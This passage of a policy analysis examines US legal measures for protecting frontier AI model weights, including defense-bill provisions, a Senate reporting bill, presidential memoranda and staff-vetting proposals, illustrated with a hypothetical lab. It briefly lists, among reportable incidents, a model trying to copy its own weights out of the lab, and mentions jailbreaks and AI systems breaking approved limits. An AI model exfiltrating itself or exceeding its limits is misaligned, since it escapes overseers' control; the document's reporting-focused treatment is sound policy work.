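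Where feasible, the extra requirements should also suit all of the Pentagon's software, with special parts for highly capable AI. Common rules are easier to administer, but a framework written mainly for ordinary software could easily omit some of the best defenses for weights, which work only because the files are so large. For example, a hardware limit on how fast data can leave a server would seriously delay someone copying terabytes of weights but hardly slow the theft of an ordinary program.

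Section 1513 is also weak on insiders. Congress told the Pentagon to address insider threats from the Pentagon's own workforce but didn't mention contractors' employees. The section's list isn't exhaustive, and the framework has to cover theft in general, so the Pentagon could add requirements for lab employees. If it followed the list closely, it might leave out the people who can most easily copy the weights. Section 1513 doesn't require lab employees to hold clearances.

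Finally, the Pentagon has to weigh the benefits of better security against delays in AI development and deployment. Labs will find it easy to describe the delays, such as engineers waiting for permission to use a cluster. The benefits are harder to estimate because they depend on the chance of a theft that may never happen or may go undetected. The Pentagon must also consider American technological leadership, which a successful theft would also damage.

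Commentators differ on how the Pentagon is likely to strike this balance. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, expect it to favor speed, citing a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins". Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, agrees that the strategy accepts more risk than Congress seems to want, but notes that the two appear to align on cybersecurity, since Hegseth's definition of responsible AI includes using it securely. The strategy also created a "Barrier Removal Board" to deal with anything that slows AI down, and a security review that delays a new model could easily become one of its targets.

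### No deadline for the rules

Congress set no deadline for the framework, the timetable it must include, or the contract requirements. The only deadline was for an update to the congressional defense committees within 180 days, which fell on June 16, 2026. Congress was more specific elsewhere in the same law, for instance in Section 1533, which gives a Pentagon team until June 1, 2027, to finish a standard method for assessing the AI models the department uses.

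*CMMC for AI?* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, warned contractors that CMMC also began with a provision in a defense law and took years to come into effect. The firm still thought the new requirements could become a standard for the wider AI industry. That is plausible if the rules cover original weights, because a lab that secured them for the Pentagon would also be protecting the model it sells to everyone else.

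In July 2026, a month after the update was due, Basumallik and colleagues still described the framework as yet to come. They advised outside experts to seek chances to comment on it and suggested that Congress might have to press for a serious cost-benefit analysis. Labs have nothing to comply with under Section 1513 until the Pentagon turns the framework into contract terms.

The partial suspension of CMMC that same month made the job harder, because Congress wants the framework to extend existing schemes such as CMMC as far as feasible. Level 3 would be the obvious starting point for the most capable models, but officials are not currently allowed to require it or an outside assessment. If the Pentagon extended CMMC to AI in its present form, a lab would assess its own protection of its weights against a standard designed for CUI.

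A self-assessment would be better than no promise, because a lab that knowingly lied about its training cluster could be sued under the False Claims Act. But a mistake as large as MORSECORP's would be serious if the system held a frontier model.

The suspension doesn't cancel Section 1513, and the Pentagon doesn't need to wait for CMMC to resume. It could write a separate clause for companies that supply highly capable models, with its own definition of the systems that hold weights and training code. A contract clause might also suit the administration politically. *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, notes that President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI and cyber defense rejected licensing for AI development. A clause, by contrast, would bind only companies that chose to do business with the Pentagon.

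### Reporting stolen weights under S. 4656

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), on June 2, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. Among other things, the bill would require companies to report security incidents if they develop or provide a "frontier artificial intelligence model" for the Pentagon. The Secretary of Defense would decide which models count, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Pentagon's AI chief.

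A lab would have 72 hours from discovery to report any of these incidents:

- theft of model weights or unauthorized access to them, including attempts by a model to copy its own weights out of the lab
- attempts by a foreign adversary to get sensitive information about a model, including through insiders
- a compromise of the lab's suppliers, software or hardware that could affect the model it provides to the Pentagon
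- tampering with training data, saved versions of a model, safety filters or similar systems

The contractor would have seven days to report serious security flaws and worrying model behavior, such as a marked increase in hacking ability that it had not already disclosed to the Pentagon. The Pentagon would pass reports to bodies including the NSA's AI Security Center and US Cyber Command, and notify the armed services committees within a week.

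The current 72-hour reporting rule in defense contracts covers incidents on systems that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI). S. 4656 would require a lab to report incidents involving any model it "developed, trained, fine-tuned, hosted, or provided", whether or not the Pentagon buys that model. A lab that supplied one designated model would therefore also have to report the theft of an unreleased model. New contracts would include this duty starting 30 days after enactment, and the Pentagon would have 90 days to add it to existing ones.

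The bill's wording could leave labs unsure what to report and how quickly. The 72-hour deadline covers credible evidence of attempted thefts, and a frontier lab might see suspicious activity every day. It also covers "material vulnerabilities" relating to the theft of weights, but security flaws in general have a seven-day deadline, so a lab might not know which applied. The Pentagon would have to issue guidance on what is serious enough to report. Without a sensible threshold, officials could receive so many minor reports that they miss an important one.

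The reporting duty could help the government warn other labs about an attack, and a lab that expected to report its failures to the Pentagon and Congress would have more reason to prevent them. But the duty wouldn't require a lab to improve its defenses, and a lab could only report thefts it discovered. The bill would also restrict autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, which may make it harder to pass than the reporting duty would be on its own.

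### What each rule reaches at one lab

Suppose Maya's lab sells a model called Heron to businesses and, under a direct contract, to the Pentagon. It has put one copy in an IL5 cloud that handles CUI and another on a Top Secret network. The lab has also trained a more capable model, Kestrel, which only its own researchers use. The training cluster holds no government information.

The table assumes that the Pentagon has written rules under Section 1513 that cover original weights, that Congress has passed S. 4656, and that the Secretary has designated Heron as a frontier model. "Yes" under S. 4656 means only that the lab must report a theft.

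| What the lab has | Facility clearance | Personnel clearance | Cybersecurity clauses and CMMC | Section 1513 | S. 4656 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron's weights on the training cluster | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Heron's copy in the IL5 cloud | No | No | Yes, mainly through the cloud clause | Yes | Yes |
| Heron's copy on the Top Secret network | Yes | Yes | No, classified rules apply | Yes | Yes |
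| Kestrel's weights | No | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Training code used for both models | No | No | No | Yes, because it produced Heron | If a foreign adversary is behind the theft |
| Training methods in researchers' heads | No | Only checks on cleared staff | No | Heron's methods, in principle | If a foreign adversary is behind the theft |

An other transaction agreement could cover anything in the table if the lab agreed to it, so it doesn't have a column.

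The main gap in Section 1513 is that it doesn't cover Kestrel's weights, because the Pentagon hasn't acquired the model. Those weights are probably the most valuable files in the lab. If the Pentagon bought Kestrel a few months later, the requirements would take effect only after the period when a thief had most to gain. Kestrel would also be easier to isolate than Heron, because it has no outside customers.

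Section 1513 might still protect Kestrel indirectly. If the lab used Kestrel to write training data for Heron, Kestrel would arguably be a component involved in Heron's development. The shared training code may matter more. A lab can put CUI on a small separate server, but it can't easily put its main training code on a system its researchers don't use. If the lab has to secure the systems that hold this code, it will probably improve security for much of the work on Kestrel too. The lab could still keep Kestrel's weights in separate storage with weaker protection, and any new method used only for Kestrel would be outside the definition.

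The Pentagon would have trouble closing this gap through the Section 1513 rules, because Congress asked for requirements tailored to the specific technologies the section covers. The Pentagon could instead negotiate broader terms with a lab, or Congress could extend the security requirements to every frontier model a contractor develops, much as S. 4656 would do for incident reports.

The definition includes details of Heron's training methods, but physical and cybersecurity standards can't stop a researcher from explaining those methods to a competitor. A lab can limit who learns a method and watch for signs that someone is being recruited. The Pentagon could require such measures, but Section 1513 doesn't specify them.

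### Related provisions in the same law

Section 1512 of the fiscal 2026 law requires a security and governance policy for all AI systems used within the Pentagon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The policy must address risks such as counterfeit parts, poisoned training data, unauthorized access and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. It could improve the security of Heron's copies on Pentagon systems but would do little to protect the originals.

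The Pentagon also had to review how it secures its AI and report to Congress by August 31, 2026. According to the Washington Examiner piece, the report should identify gaps and recommend any new powers or resources the Pentagon needs. Officials could use the report to ask for authority over contractors' unreleased models.

Section 6601 requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states. The NSA spies on foreign communications and helps protect US government systems. Kraus adds that the work belongs to the agency's AI Security Center and concerns "advanced AI technologies". Neither Kraus nor the Congressional Research Service says the guidance covers only AI that the government buys, so it could be useful for Kestrel as well as Heron.

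The NSA's guidance isn't binding on labs, but it could still be valuable. The NSA knows more than any lab about how foreign intelligence services operate, and its guidance should deal with sabotage as well as theft, unlike RAND's security levels. The Pentagon could make parts of the guidance binding on contractors by including them in the Section 1513 requirements.

### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

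Congress began work on the next defense bill before the Pentagon had worked with these provisions for a full year. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains the cyber subcommittee's text from May 2026. Its Sections 1512 and 1513 are different provisions from those with the same numbers in the 2026 law.

The new Section 1512 would create a process for putting AI models on the Pentagon's shared platforms, with a goal of 30 days from public release. The process would have to comply with the security framework from the 2026 law's Section 1513. Thirty days is very little time to examine how a lab protected a model during training. The Pentagon could more easily achieve both speed and security if it inspected each lab's systems periodically and relied on the results for every new model. These inspections could also help protect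 unreleased models on the same systems.

The subcommittee's Section 1501 would set up a Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. It would protect contractors from being punished by the department just for reporting problems in good faith. An "incident" would mean that an AI system had caused harm, broken its approved limits, performed badly, or come close to causing serious harm, so the theft of a model's weights wouldn't normally qualify. A flaw that let someone tamper with the model could count as a vulnerability.

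These provisions may have changed since May. The House passed its version of the bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version on July 14 because of the war with Iran (CBS News, 2026, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). On July 23, the Senate's leaders withdrew the motion to begin debate (BillTrack50, 2026, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*).

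By mid-October, the House had passed its bill, but the Senate had only a committee version. Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Tiahrt (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the defense bill on November 17, in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*. Basumallik and colleagues had expected few other chances to pass AI legislation in an election year, so the final defense bill may be the most realistic way for S. 4656's reporting duty to become law soon.

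## What the 2024 and 2026 presidential memoranda ask of labs

Two presidents have issued orders about protecting frontier AI from foreign spies. Joe Biden signed NSM-25, a national security memorandum on AI, on October 24, 2024. Donald Trump replaced it with NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026. Both presidents addressed their orders to cabinet secretaries and agency heads, not to companies, so the memoranda affect labs only through what agencies offer them, buy from them or refuse to buy.

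### Protection and testing under NSM-25

Section 3.2 of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made it government policy to protect American companies' AI secrets from foreign intelligence services and to help the companies where necessary. Biden used the term "critical technical artifacts" for information that would make it much cheaper for an outsider to recreate or use a model's capabilities. This included model weights and, in some cases, training data and code.

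Biden did not build a security rule on this definition and attached only one specific task to it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign deals for security risks, had to consider whether a deal would expose weights, training techniques or similar knowledge. This could have helped with a problem that facility clearances leave open. For example, the committee might have objected to an investment agreement that entitled a Gulf fund to technical reports on a lab's commercial models, provided it had jurisdiction over the deal.

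The other main tasks also fell to agencies:

| Task in NSM-25 | Deadline | What a lab could expect |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend intelligence priorities that would help agencies spot foreign threats to American AI | January 22, 2025 | Perhaps better warnings |
| Build the NSA's capacity for classified tests of models' hacking ability | February 21, 2025 | An invitation it could refuse |
| List the critical points in the AI supply chain and how foreigners might compromise them | April 22, 2025 | Perhaps help with weak points |
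| Seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release | April 22, 2025 | An invitation it could refuse |
| Recommend changes to the rules for buying AI | May 22, 2025 | Perhaps new contract terms |

Under section 3.3, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute led the unclassified tests covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and harmful autonomous behavior. The NSA and the Energy Department were responsible for classified tests of cyber and nuclear risks. If officials found that a model could seriously harm the public, the institute would tell the developer and might recommend safeguards, but NSM-25 gave it no power to delay the release.

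These tests measured what a model could do, not how well the lab guarded it, so a lab could cooperate with all of them and still keep its weights on a poorly protected cluster. Testing could also create another copy to protect, because the Energy Department had to set up ways to transfer companies' models to its facilities quickly and securely.

Of the voluntary tests, the nuclear one was the most likely to lead to a legal duty. The Energy Department's yearly assessment had to consider whether a model's nuclear knowledge called for corrective action under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts nuclear weapons data. But any resulting duty would have come from the Act, which applied to labs before NSM-25 and still does.

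The procurement task in section 4.1 came closest to a contract rule for weights. A working group had to recommend ways to measure the "safety, security, and trustworthiness" of AI that defense and intelligence agencies bought. Biden's definition of AI security included protecting models from theft, so the group could have proposed judging vendors on how well they guarded their weights. The council that writes federal purchasing rules would have had to consider that proposal, but not to adopt it. Congress took a firmer approach 14 months later with Section 1513.

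NSM-25 mentions security clearances only once, in section 4.1, where Biden told agencies to speed them up where appropriate to fill their own AI jobs. This might have helped an engineer who left a lab for the NSA get cleared faster, but it did not speed up clearances for engineers who stayed at the lab. Biden also called it a national security priority to let skilled foreign AI researchers work in the United States, with suitable vetting as they arrived. The memorandum contains no request for labs to vet these researchers again before giving them access to model weights.

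Biden left office two days before the 90-day deadlines, so most of the work fell to an administration that later scrapped the memorandum. The institute and its British counterpart did some of the testing, publishing pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 that December, although they tested Claude before Biden signed NSM-25. It is harder to tell which security tasks agencies completed, because their progress reports went to the president rather than the public.

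### NSPM-11 and help for "willing" companies

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded Biden's NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The administration complained in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, that NSM-25 had imposed "ideological mandates" and made the military dependent on single vendors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes NSPM-11 as part of a wider effort to speed up AI development and roll back Biden-era oversight.

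The category of critical technical artifacts disappeared with NSM-25, and NSPM-11 never mentions model weights. Yet Trump's order to help labs with security is more specific than Biden's. Section 4(c) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the country's most advanced AI. The help may include:

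- sharing intelligence about threats
- joint exercises in which friendly attackers test AI systems
- assistance with vetting personnel
- security research that companies can't do alone
- better physical security and cybersecurity for data centers
- technical support like the support defense contractors receive

A lab doesn't need a contract, a clearance or any government information to qualify for help under Section 4(c). The NSA could help Maya's lab protect Kestrel, the unreleased model that clearances and CUI rules don't cover and Section 1513 probably doesn't either. It could also help with the original weights, training code and uncleared researchers. Section 4(c) covers more than any of the binding rules, but only because labs can decline the help. The agencies must develop partnerships but can choose what to include in them.

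Trump didn't explain what help with vetting would involve. He didn't change the clearance rules, so for most researchers the help would have to be something other than a clearance. For instance, an agency might check an applicant's claimed identity or warn a lab that a foreign intelligence service had approached an employee. Such help could cover foreign researchers such as Maya's husband, who can't hold a clearance.

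Section 5(e) also gave the NSA, the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to develop baseline AI security practices. The stated purpose is to protect "America's most critical AI systems", which could easily include a frontier lab's models. But the practices are for the "national security enterprise", which NSPM-11 defines as government agencies. A lab would have to follow them only if an agency put them in a contract or the Pentagon used them for the Section 1513 requirements.

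As DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, the directive told agencies to guard frontier models and the data centers that run them. But the agencies need a lab's consent to guard models and data centers that the lab owns.

### Terms for labs that sell to the military

Trump was tougher on companies that already supply national security agencies. The News International's *US plans to accelerate development and use of AI for national security* (2026) noted that NSPM-11 followed the clash between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This could affect several labs, because the Pentagon had announced agreements in May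 2026 with eight AI companies to put their technology on classified networks.

Suppose the Pentagon depends on Heron, the model that Maya's lab also sells to businesses. The lab couldn't keep a way to turn off the military's copy remotely, and it would need approval before changing how that copy behaves. These limits wouldn't matter much on an isolated network, which the lab can't reach from outside, but they would matter more if the Pentagon used Heron on the lab's own servers, where the lab can normally close a customer's account. The Pentagon might then insist on a copy it controlled, which would add another set of weights to guard.

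The rule could also slow the response to an attack. If the lab found an intruder tampering with Heron, a badly drafted clause could make it wait for permission to shut the model down. But section 2(c) applies to adversaries as well as companies, which gives officials another reason to ask for evidence that nobody tampered with Heron during training.

Section 3(b) requires agency heads, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the policies in section 2. This includes work as a subcontractor, so a lab that sells to the Pentagon through Palantir could lose that business too. An agency can end a contract for default, when the company has broken its terms, or for convenience, even if the company has done nothing wrong. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, for example to keep sharing threat intelligence, but must report each one to the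 White House within 30 days.

Officials could try to use section 3(b) against a lab with poor security, because section 2 calls for "rigorous security and functionality measures" for the systems agencies adopt. A contractor that kept delivering compromised models would be an obvious target, but a lab that lost Kestrel's weights from its research cluster probably wouldn't be, because no agency had adopted Kestrel. Section 2 mostly describes what the government should do, though, so officials have a lot of room to decide when a company's conduct is inconsistent with it.

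### What agencies have produced

The 90-day deadlines in NSPM-11 passed on September 3, 2026, and the 120-day deadlines on October 3. The clearest public sign of the partnerships came on December 8, when the NSA announced that it was working with AI labs against foreign intelligence services "actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The published extracts don't name the labs, describe the help or mention NSPM-11, so the work may have begun earlier or under another program.

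Agencies have also addressed the one threat that section 4(c) names, malicious distillation. Distillation means training a model on another model's answers to give it some of the same abilities. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that in September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that six China-based companies had used it on a large scale against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Labs without a partnership can use a public warning too. But someone can distill a model through an ordinary customer account, so better defenses against distillation wouldn't necessarily make the weights harder to steal.

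The NSA also has a key role in the government's new voluntary model-testing program. In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director had not said which companies were taking part.

Progress on the other tasks is hard to judge from outside. Four White House offices have to review the baseline security practices before publication, and NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex. Agencies could therefore have met both deadlines without the public seeing anything.

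### Whether help achieves more than orders

The best argument for the government helping labs is that it knows things they can't find out themselves, such as which researchers a foreign intelligence service is trying to recruit. Nevo and colleagues thought that reaching SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable states, would probably take help from the national security community. A law requiring labs to reach SL5 would not necessarily give them access to what the government knows.

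Government help may also cover more of a lab's systems than binding rules do. Companies can limit the cost of complying with a rule by keeping the number of covered systems small, as they do with classified work and CUI. A lab that wants the NSA's advice has a reason to show the agency its weakest systems. Labs may also be more open with an agency that is trying to help them. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. The standard contract rules didn't require them to share that.

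But a lab can decline, and it is most likely to do so when the help would lead to burdensome changes. A briefing on foreign spies takes only an afternoon, but advice to cut the number of people with access to weights could slow research for years, and a competitor might ignore the same advice. Google DeepMind has recommended SL4 for some future models only if the whole field adopts it, and voluntary partnerships can't ensure that it will. Some labs may also hesitate to show their weaknesses to an agency that spies on foreign communications, especially if they have many customers abroad. The NSA hasn't named its partners, so customers and investors can't pressure a lab that refused.

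Partnerships can also end abruptly. Trump rescinded NSM-25 in one sentence, and a later president could do the same to NSPM-11. The Pentagon, one of the agencies in charge of the partnerships, labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026. A lab in a dispute like that might find it harder to get help or be less willing to accept it.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then paused AI-powered work on cryptography at the NSA's request, according to the Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which relied on two anonymous sources. This suggests that labs can find it hard to refuse the agency, though VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every lab had complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the research, so the government was partly dealing with weak security by asking the labs not to produce it.

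One of the sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, so at least one lab was apparently willing to make a real sacrifice. Stopping one line of research is still much simpler than rebuilding a training cluster. The episode could also make labs less open, because a company that expects a pause may take longer to report its next discovery. The case for help is strong for defenses against the most capable states, since labs probably can't build them alone. It is much weaker for basic protections that a lab knows how to install but has decided not to pay for.

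### A lab with no government work

Neither memorandum requires a lab without government work to protect its weights, vet its staff or report a theft. Such a lab could have turned down the tests under NSM-25 and can turn down a partnership under NSPM-11. It also has no contract to lose under Section 3(b). Other laws still apply, such as export controls and the restrictions on nuclear weapons data.

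The NSA may want to go further for cryptography. Geo News reports that the agency has shown AI companies draft rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and give the agency a first look at important findings. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. According to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), the NSA denied on December 8 that it was slowing down technology, apparently in response to such reports.

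The existing clearance system would be a poor fit for such a rule, because officials would find a company's privately funded mathematics as hard to classify as its weights. Labs would also have to seek exemptions for foreign cryptographers or keep them away from important research. One source told Reuters that some of these researchers feared losing access to their own work. The security expert Christopher Soghoian argued that foreign AI companies would do the research instead. If the NSA found a legal way to impose the rule on every lab, even labs without government contracts would need cleared staff for research they funded themselves.

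## Proposals to vet the staff who handle sensitive models

The government won't give an engineer a security clearance just because they can copy a lab's best model, and it can't clear most foreign researchers. Proposals to fill this gap range from better checks by employers to an AI project run by the Pentagon.

### Graded checks by the employer

The lightest proposal leaves every decision to the lab. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 Just Security article by Khawam and Schnabel, proposes that labs vet each employee in proportion to the harm that person's access could do. Federal agencies already base the depth of vetting on how much damage they estimate someone in a given position could cause, according to the government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet*.

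At Maya's lab, where only researchers use the unreleased model Kestrel, the tiers might look like this:

| Group | Check before access | Later checks | If a serious concern comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary staff, such as payroll and sales | Immigration status, and a search for the name on government restriction lists | Repeat searches of the lists | The lab looks into the match before giving access |
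| People who query Kestrel or test models for weapons and hacking skills | Also a review of travel, business ties and continuing contacts with certain countries | Logs of what they ask the model and what it answers | They work on released models only |
| The few who can move weights or switch off safeguards | Also a detailed questionnaire, judged by guidelines like those for clearances | Continuous vetting | They lose direct access to weights but may keep a research job |

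The article suggests the checks but leaves the consequences to the lab, so the last column is only one reasonable choice. That choice lets a lab act on a modest suspicion without ending someone's career. Maya's husband has the same access to weights as she does, so he would go through the same checks, whatever his citizenship.

These tiers are based on access to models, so they fit algorithmic secrets poorly. A researcher might know the lab's best training method without being able to move any model weights. The lab could put everyone who knows such a method in the middle tier, but that tier might then include most of its research staff.

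The SL5 Task Force, the industry group that Thiergart co-leads, has drafted a stricter system. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sorts every position into five sensitivity levels. Even at the lowest level, employees would fill in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's questionnaire, and the lab would check their answers against sources that a company may lawfully use. At the top two levels, the lab would also interview employees and their references.

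The lab would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, whereas a cleared contractor updates the government's questionnaire every five years. From level 3, staff would report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Level 4 would add notice of travel, and level 5 would add restrictions that continue after a person leaves the lab. The lab could suspend a person's access if monitoring found signs of risk.

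Only people approved at level 5 could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and two of them would always have to be present. The March 2026 draft puts every place where staff connect to the isolated research network inside such an area, so much of the research team might need level 5 approval or a permanent escort. The SL5 Task Force's *PS-3 Personnel Screening*, a later version of the screening rule, focuses on people with unescorted access to the systems that hold weights.

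A lab could adopt either system now, and people from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, though they may not endorse it. But a lab can't search intelligence files, so it could easily miss a trained agent with a clean record. It also has less power to get honest answers, because lying to an employer usually risks only the job, while lying on the government's form is a federal crime. Thiergart and colleagues accept that private vetting is "inherently limited" and leave open whether it could ever be enough for SL5.

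### Checks with the government's help

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), describes two ways the government could supply what employers lack without giving anyone a clearance.

In the simpler proposal, a lab sends an agency the names of people who are about to get sensitive access. The agency searches its databases for ties to foreign intelligence services, terrorism or serious crime, and replies with a pass or a fail. The government already checks port workers' identities, criminal records and links to terrorism. Chemical plants once had to screen staff against the terrorist watchlist, and that program found at least ten people with suspected terrorist links who were seeking access.

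Ten matches show that such a search can find someone, but terrorists on a watchlist are easier to find this way than spies, because an intelligence service would avoid sending someone the FBI already knew about. The databases can also contain old or incomplete information, and a lab that receives only the word "fail" cannot spot a mistake.

The other option is a tailored investigation. DCSA, the clearance agency, would carry out selected parts of a clearance investigation, such as checking for links to foreign intelligence, and share its findings with the lab. The lab would then decide whether to hire the person or limit their access. Investigators could also examine foreign nationals, so this option would be the most useful form of government help for a research team like Maya's. DCSA would need new legal authority and procedures, and it already has a backlog.

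In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, proposes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead work with DCSA on a screening process for staff with access to sensitive AI systems. Nevo cites as a precedent the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, which require nuclear plant operators to vet workers before giving them unescorted access. Nevo also wants clear ways for lab staff to report threats to the government, and perhaps special protection for people who could undermine a system on their own. Background checks are mostly a search for reasons to distrust employees, whereas these measures would help an employee whom a foreign service tries to blackmail.

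NSPM-11 already offers vetting help to companies that want it, so an agency could try some of these proposals soon. However, the memorandum gives DCSA no new powers to investigate private citizens.

### Clearances for people who can reach weights

The government could also extend actual clearances to lab employees who do no classified work. Mitch and colleagues list this as an option for researchers in sensitive roles whose work officials consider in the national interest. DCSA would investigate them fully and enroll them in continuous vetting. This would protect model weights only if the lab required a clearance for access to them.

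Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for clearances and much stricter vetting at the labs in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Nevo more cautiously proposes faster clearances for key staff so that they can read intelligence about threats, but does not propose requiring a clearance to handle model weights.

In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Nevo said that most work at a lab doesn't require direct access to the full weights of a frontier model, so the strictest rules would affect only small groups. If each of five labs had 30 people with that access, their 150 cases would barely add to the clearance backlog.

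The citizenship rule is a much bigger obstacle. Maya could get a clearance and keep her access, while her husband would have to give up his even if an investigation would have found nothing wrong. The lab could replace him if he were one of 30 custodians who mainly looked after files. Replacing him would be harder if he were the only person who knew how to fix a failed training run.

### A project run by the Pentagon

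Some people want the government to build the most advanced AI itself, in a secure project like the one that built the atomic bomb. In June, North Carolina congressman Harrigan proposed a small step in this direction, an amendment to the fiscal 2027 defense bill (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). It would order the Pentagon to "assess the value" of a centralized, highly secure project to develop artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide range of fields.

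The study would examine the project's size, location, staffing, chain of command and defenses against espionage. It would not start the project or require vetting for anyone at a private lab. Harrigan also asked the Pentagon to plan how to protect weights and the "core insights" behind advanced AI, which would include training methods.

Harrigan's text includes a request to consider borrowing from the Energy Department's handling of Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons information. The request is only for a review, but it could affect researchers more than any other part of the text. If Congress created a similar category for AI, it could, like Restricted Data, cover weights and methods that a lab had developed with its own money. People might then need government approval to continue research they were already doing.

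A less drastic approach would have the government own the buildings but not the research. Nevo proposes data centers built to SL5 for tens of billions of dollars, which government and industry would run jointly, on the model of the Energy Department's national laboratories. Only vetted people with work there could enter. Houchin's separate amendment to the same bill, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), proposed a Pentagon program to build and test prototypes of highly secure data centers. A lab that discovered one of its models was dangerous could send that model to such a site without moving all its researchers there.

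A full government project would demand much more of its staff. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak. Its scientists at Los Alamos lived behind fences, and officials monitored their contact with the outside world. Today's AI researchers can easily find other work. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. If private labs kept operating alongside the project, they would recruit those engineers, and spies could still target the labs' own model weights. If the project replaced private labs, the country would lose the work of any researcher who couldn't pass the vetting or didn't want to live under such restrictions.

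### The foreign researchers whom strict rules would exclude

The large share of AI researchers born or educated abroad complicates every proposal that depends on citizenship. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, that in July 2023 roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracks AI talent, found that 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences such as NeurIPS in 2024 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. It also found that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions.

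None of these figures measures how many people a citizenship rule would exclude. Someone born in Shanghai may now be an American citizen who can hold a clearance, and some people with foreign degrees have always been Americans. The labs don't publish figures for their own staff. The share of leading researchers without US citizenship must be lower than 70 percent, but it could still be high enough that losing them would damage a lab more than many thefts would.

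The Commerce Department briefly imposed a nationality bar on one lab in 2026. In a letter on June 12, it told Anthropic that the company would need a license before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The letter explicitly included "foreign national Anthropic employees", according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defense think tank RUSI. Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier, and officials worried that adversaries could exploit a possible jailbreak.

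Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for all customers, including Americans. Its foreign employees also lost access. The department lifted the order on June 30 after two weeks of negotiation, but only for those two models, and it could issue a similar order to any lab. Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign staff at American labs from frontier models, according to Just Security, which cites *The Information*. Industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order that month.

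The order was a very blunt defense against insiders. It treated a Canadian engineer with no worrying contacts the same as a Chinese engineer with close ties to a state laboratory, and it would not have barred an American whom a spy had bribed. It also controlled who could use the models but did not make the lab guard their weights any better.

There is still a serious case for considering nationality, because a foreign government may be able to threaten an employee's relatives, and even an employee with a spotless record may give in. Citizenship is also much easier to check than loyalty. But officials can consider family pressure without a nationality bar, as they already do when a citizen like Maya has relatives abroad. A bar would also miss naturalized Americans whose parents still live in China, while excluding Chinese citizens who have no close family there.

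Vetting could even help China, the country it was meant to guard against. China recruits AI researchers through programs such as Qiming, and an engineer who can no longer do useful work in California has more reason to accept an offer. That engineer would take along whatever training methods they remember.

### Technology control plans and licenses

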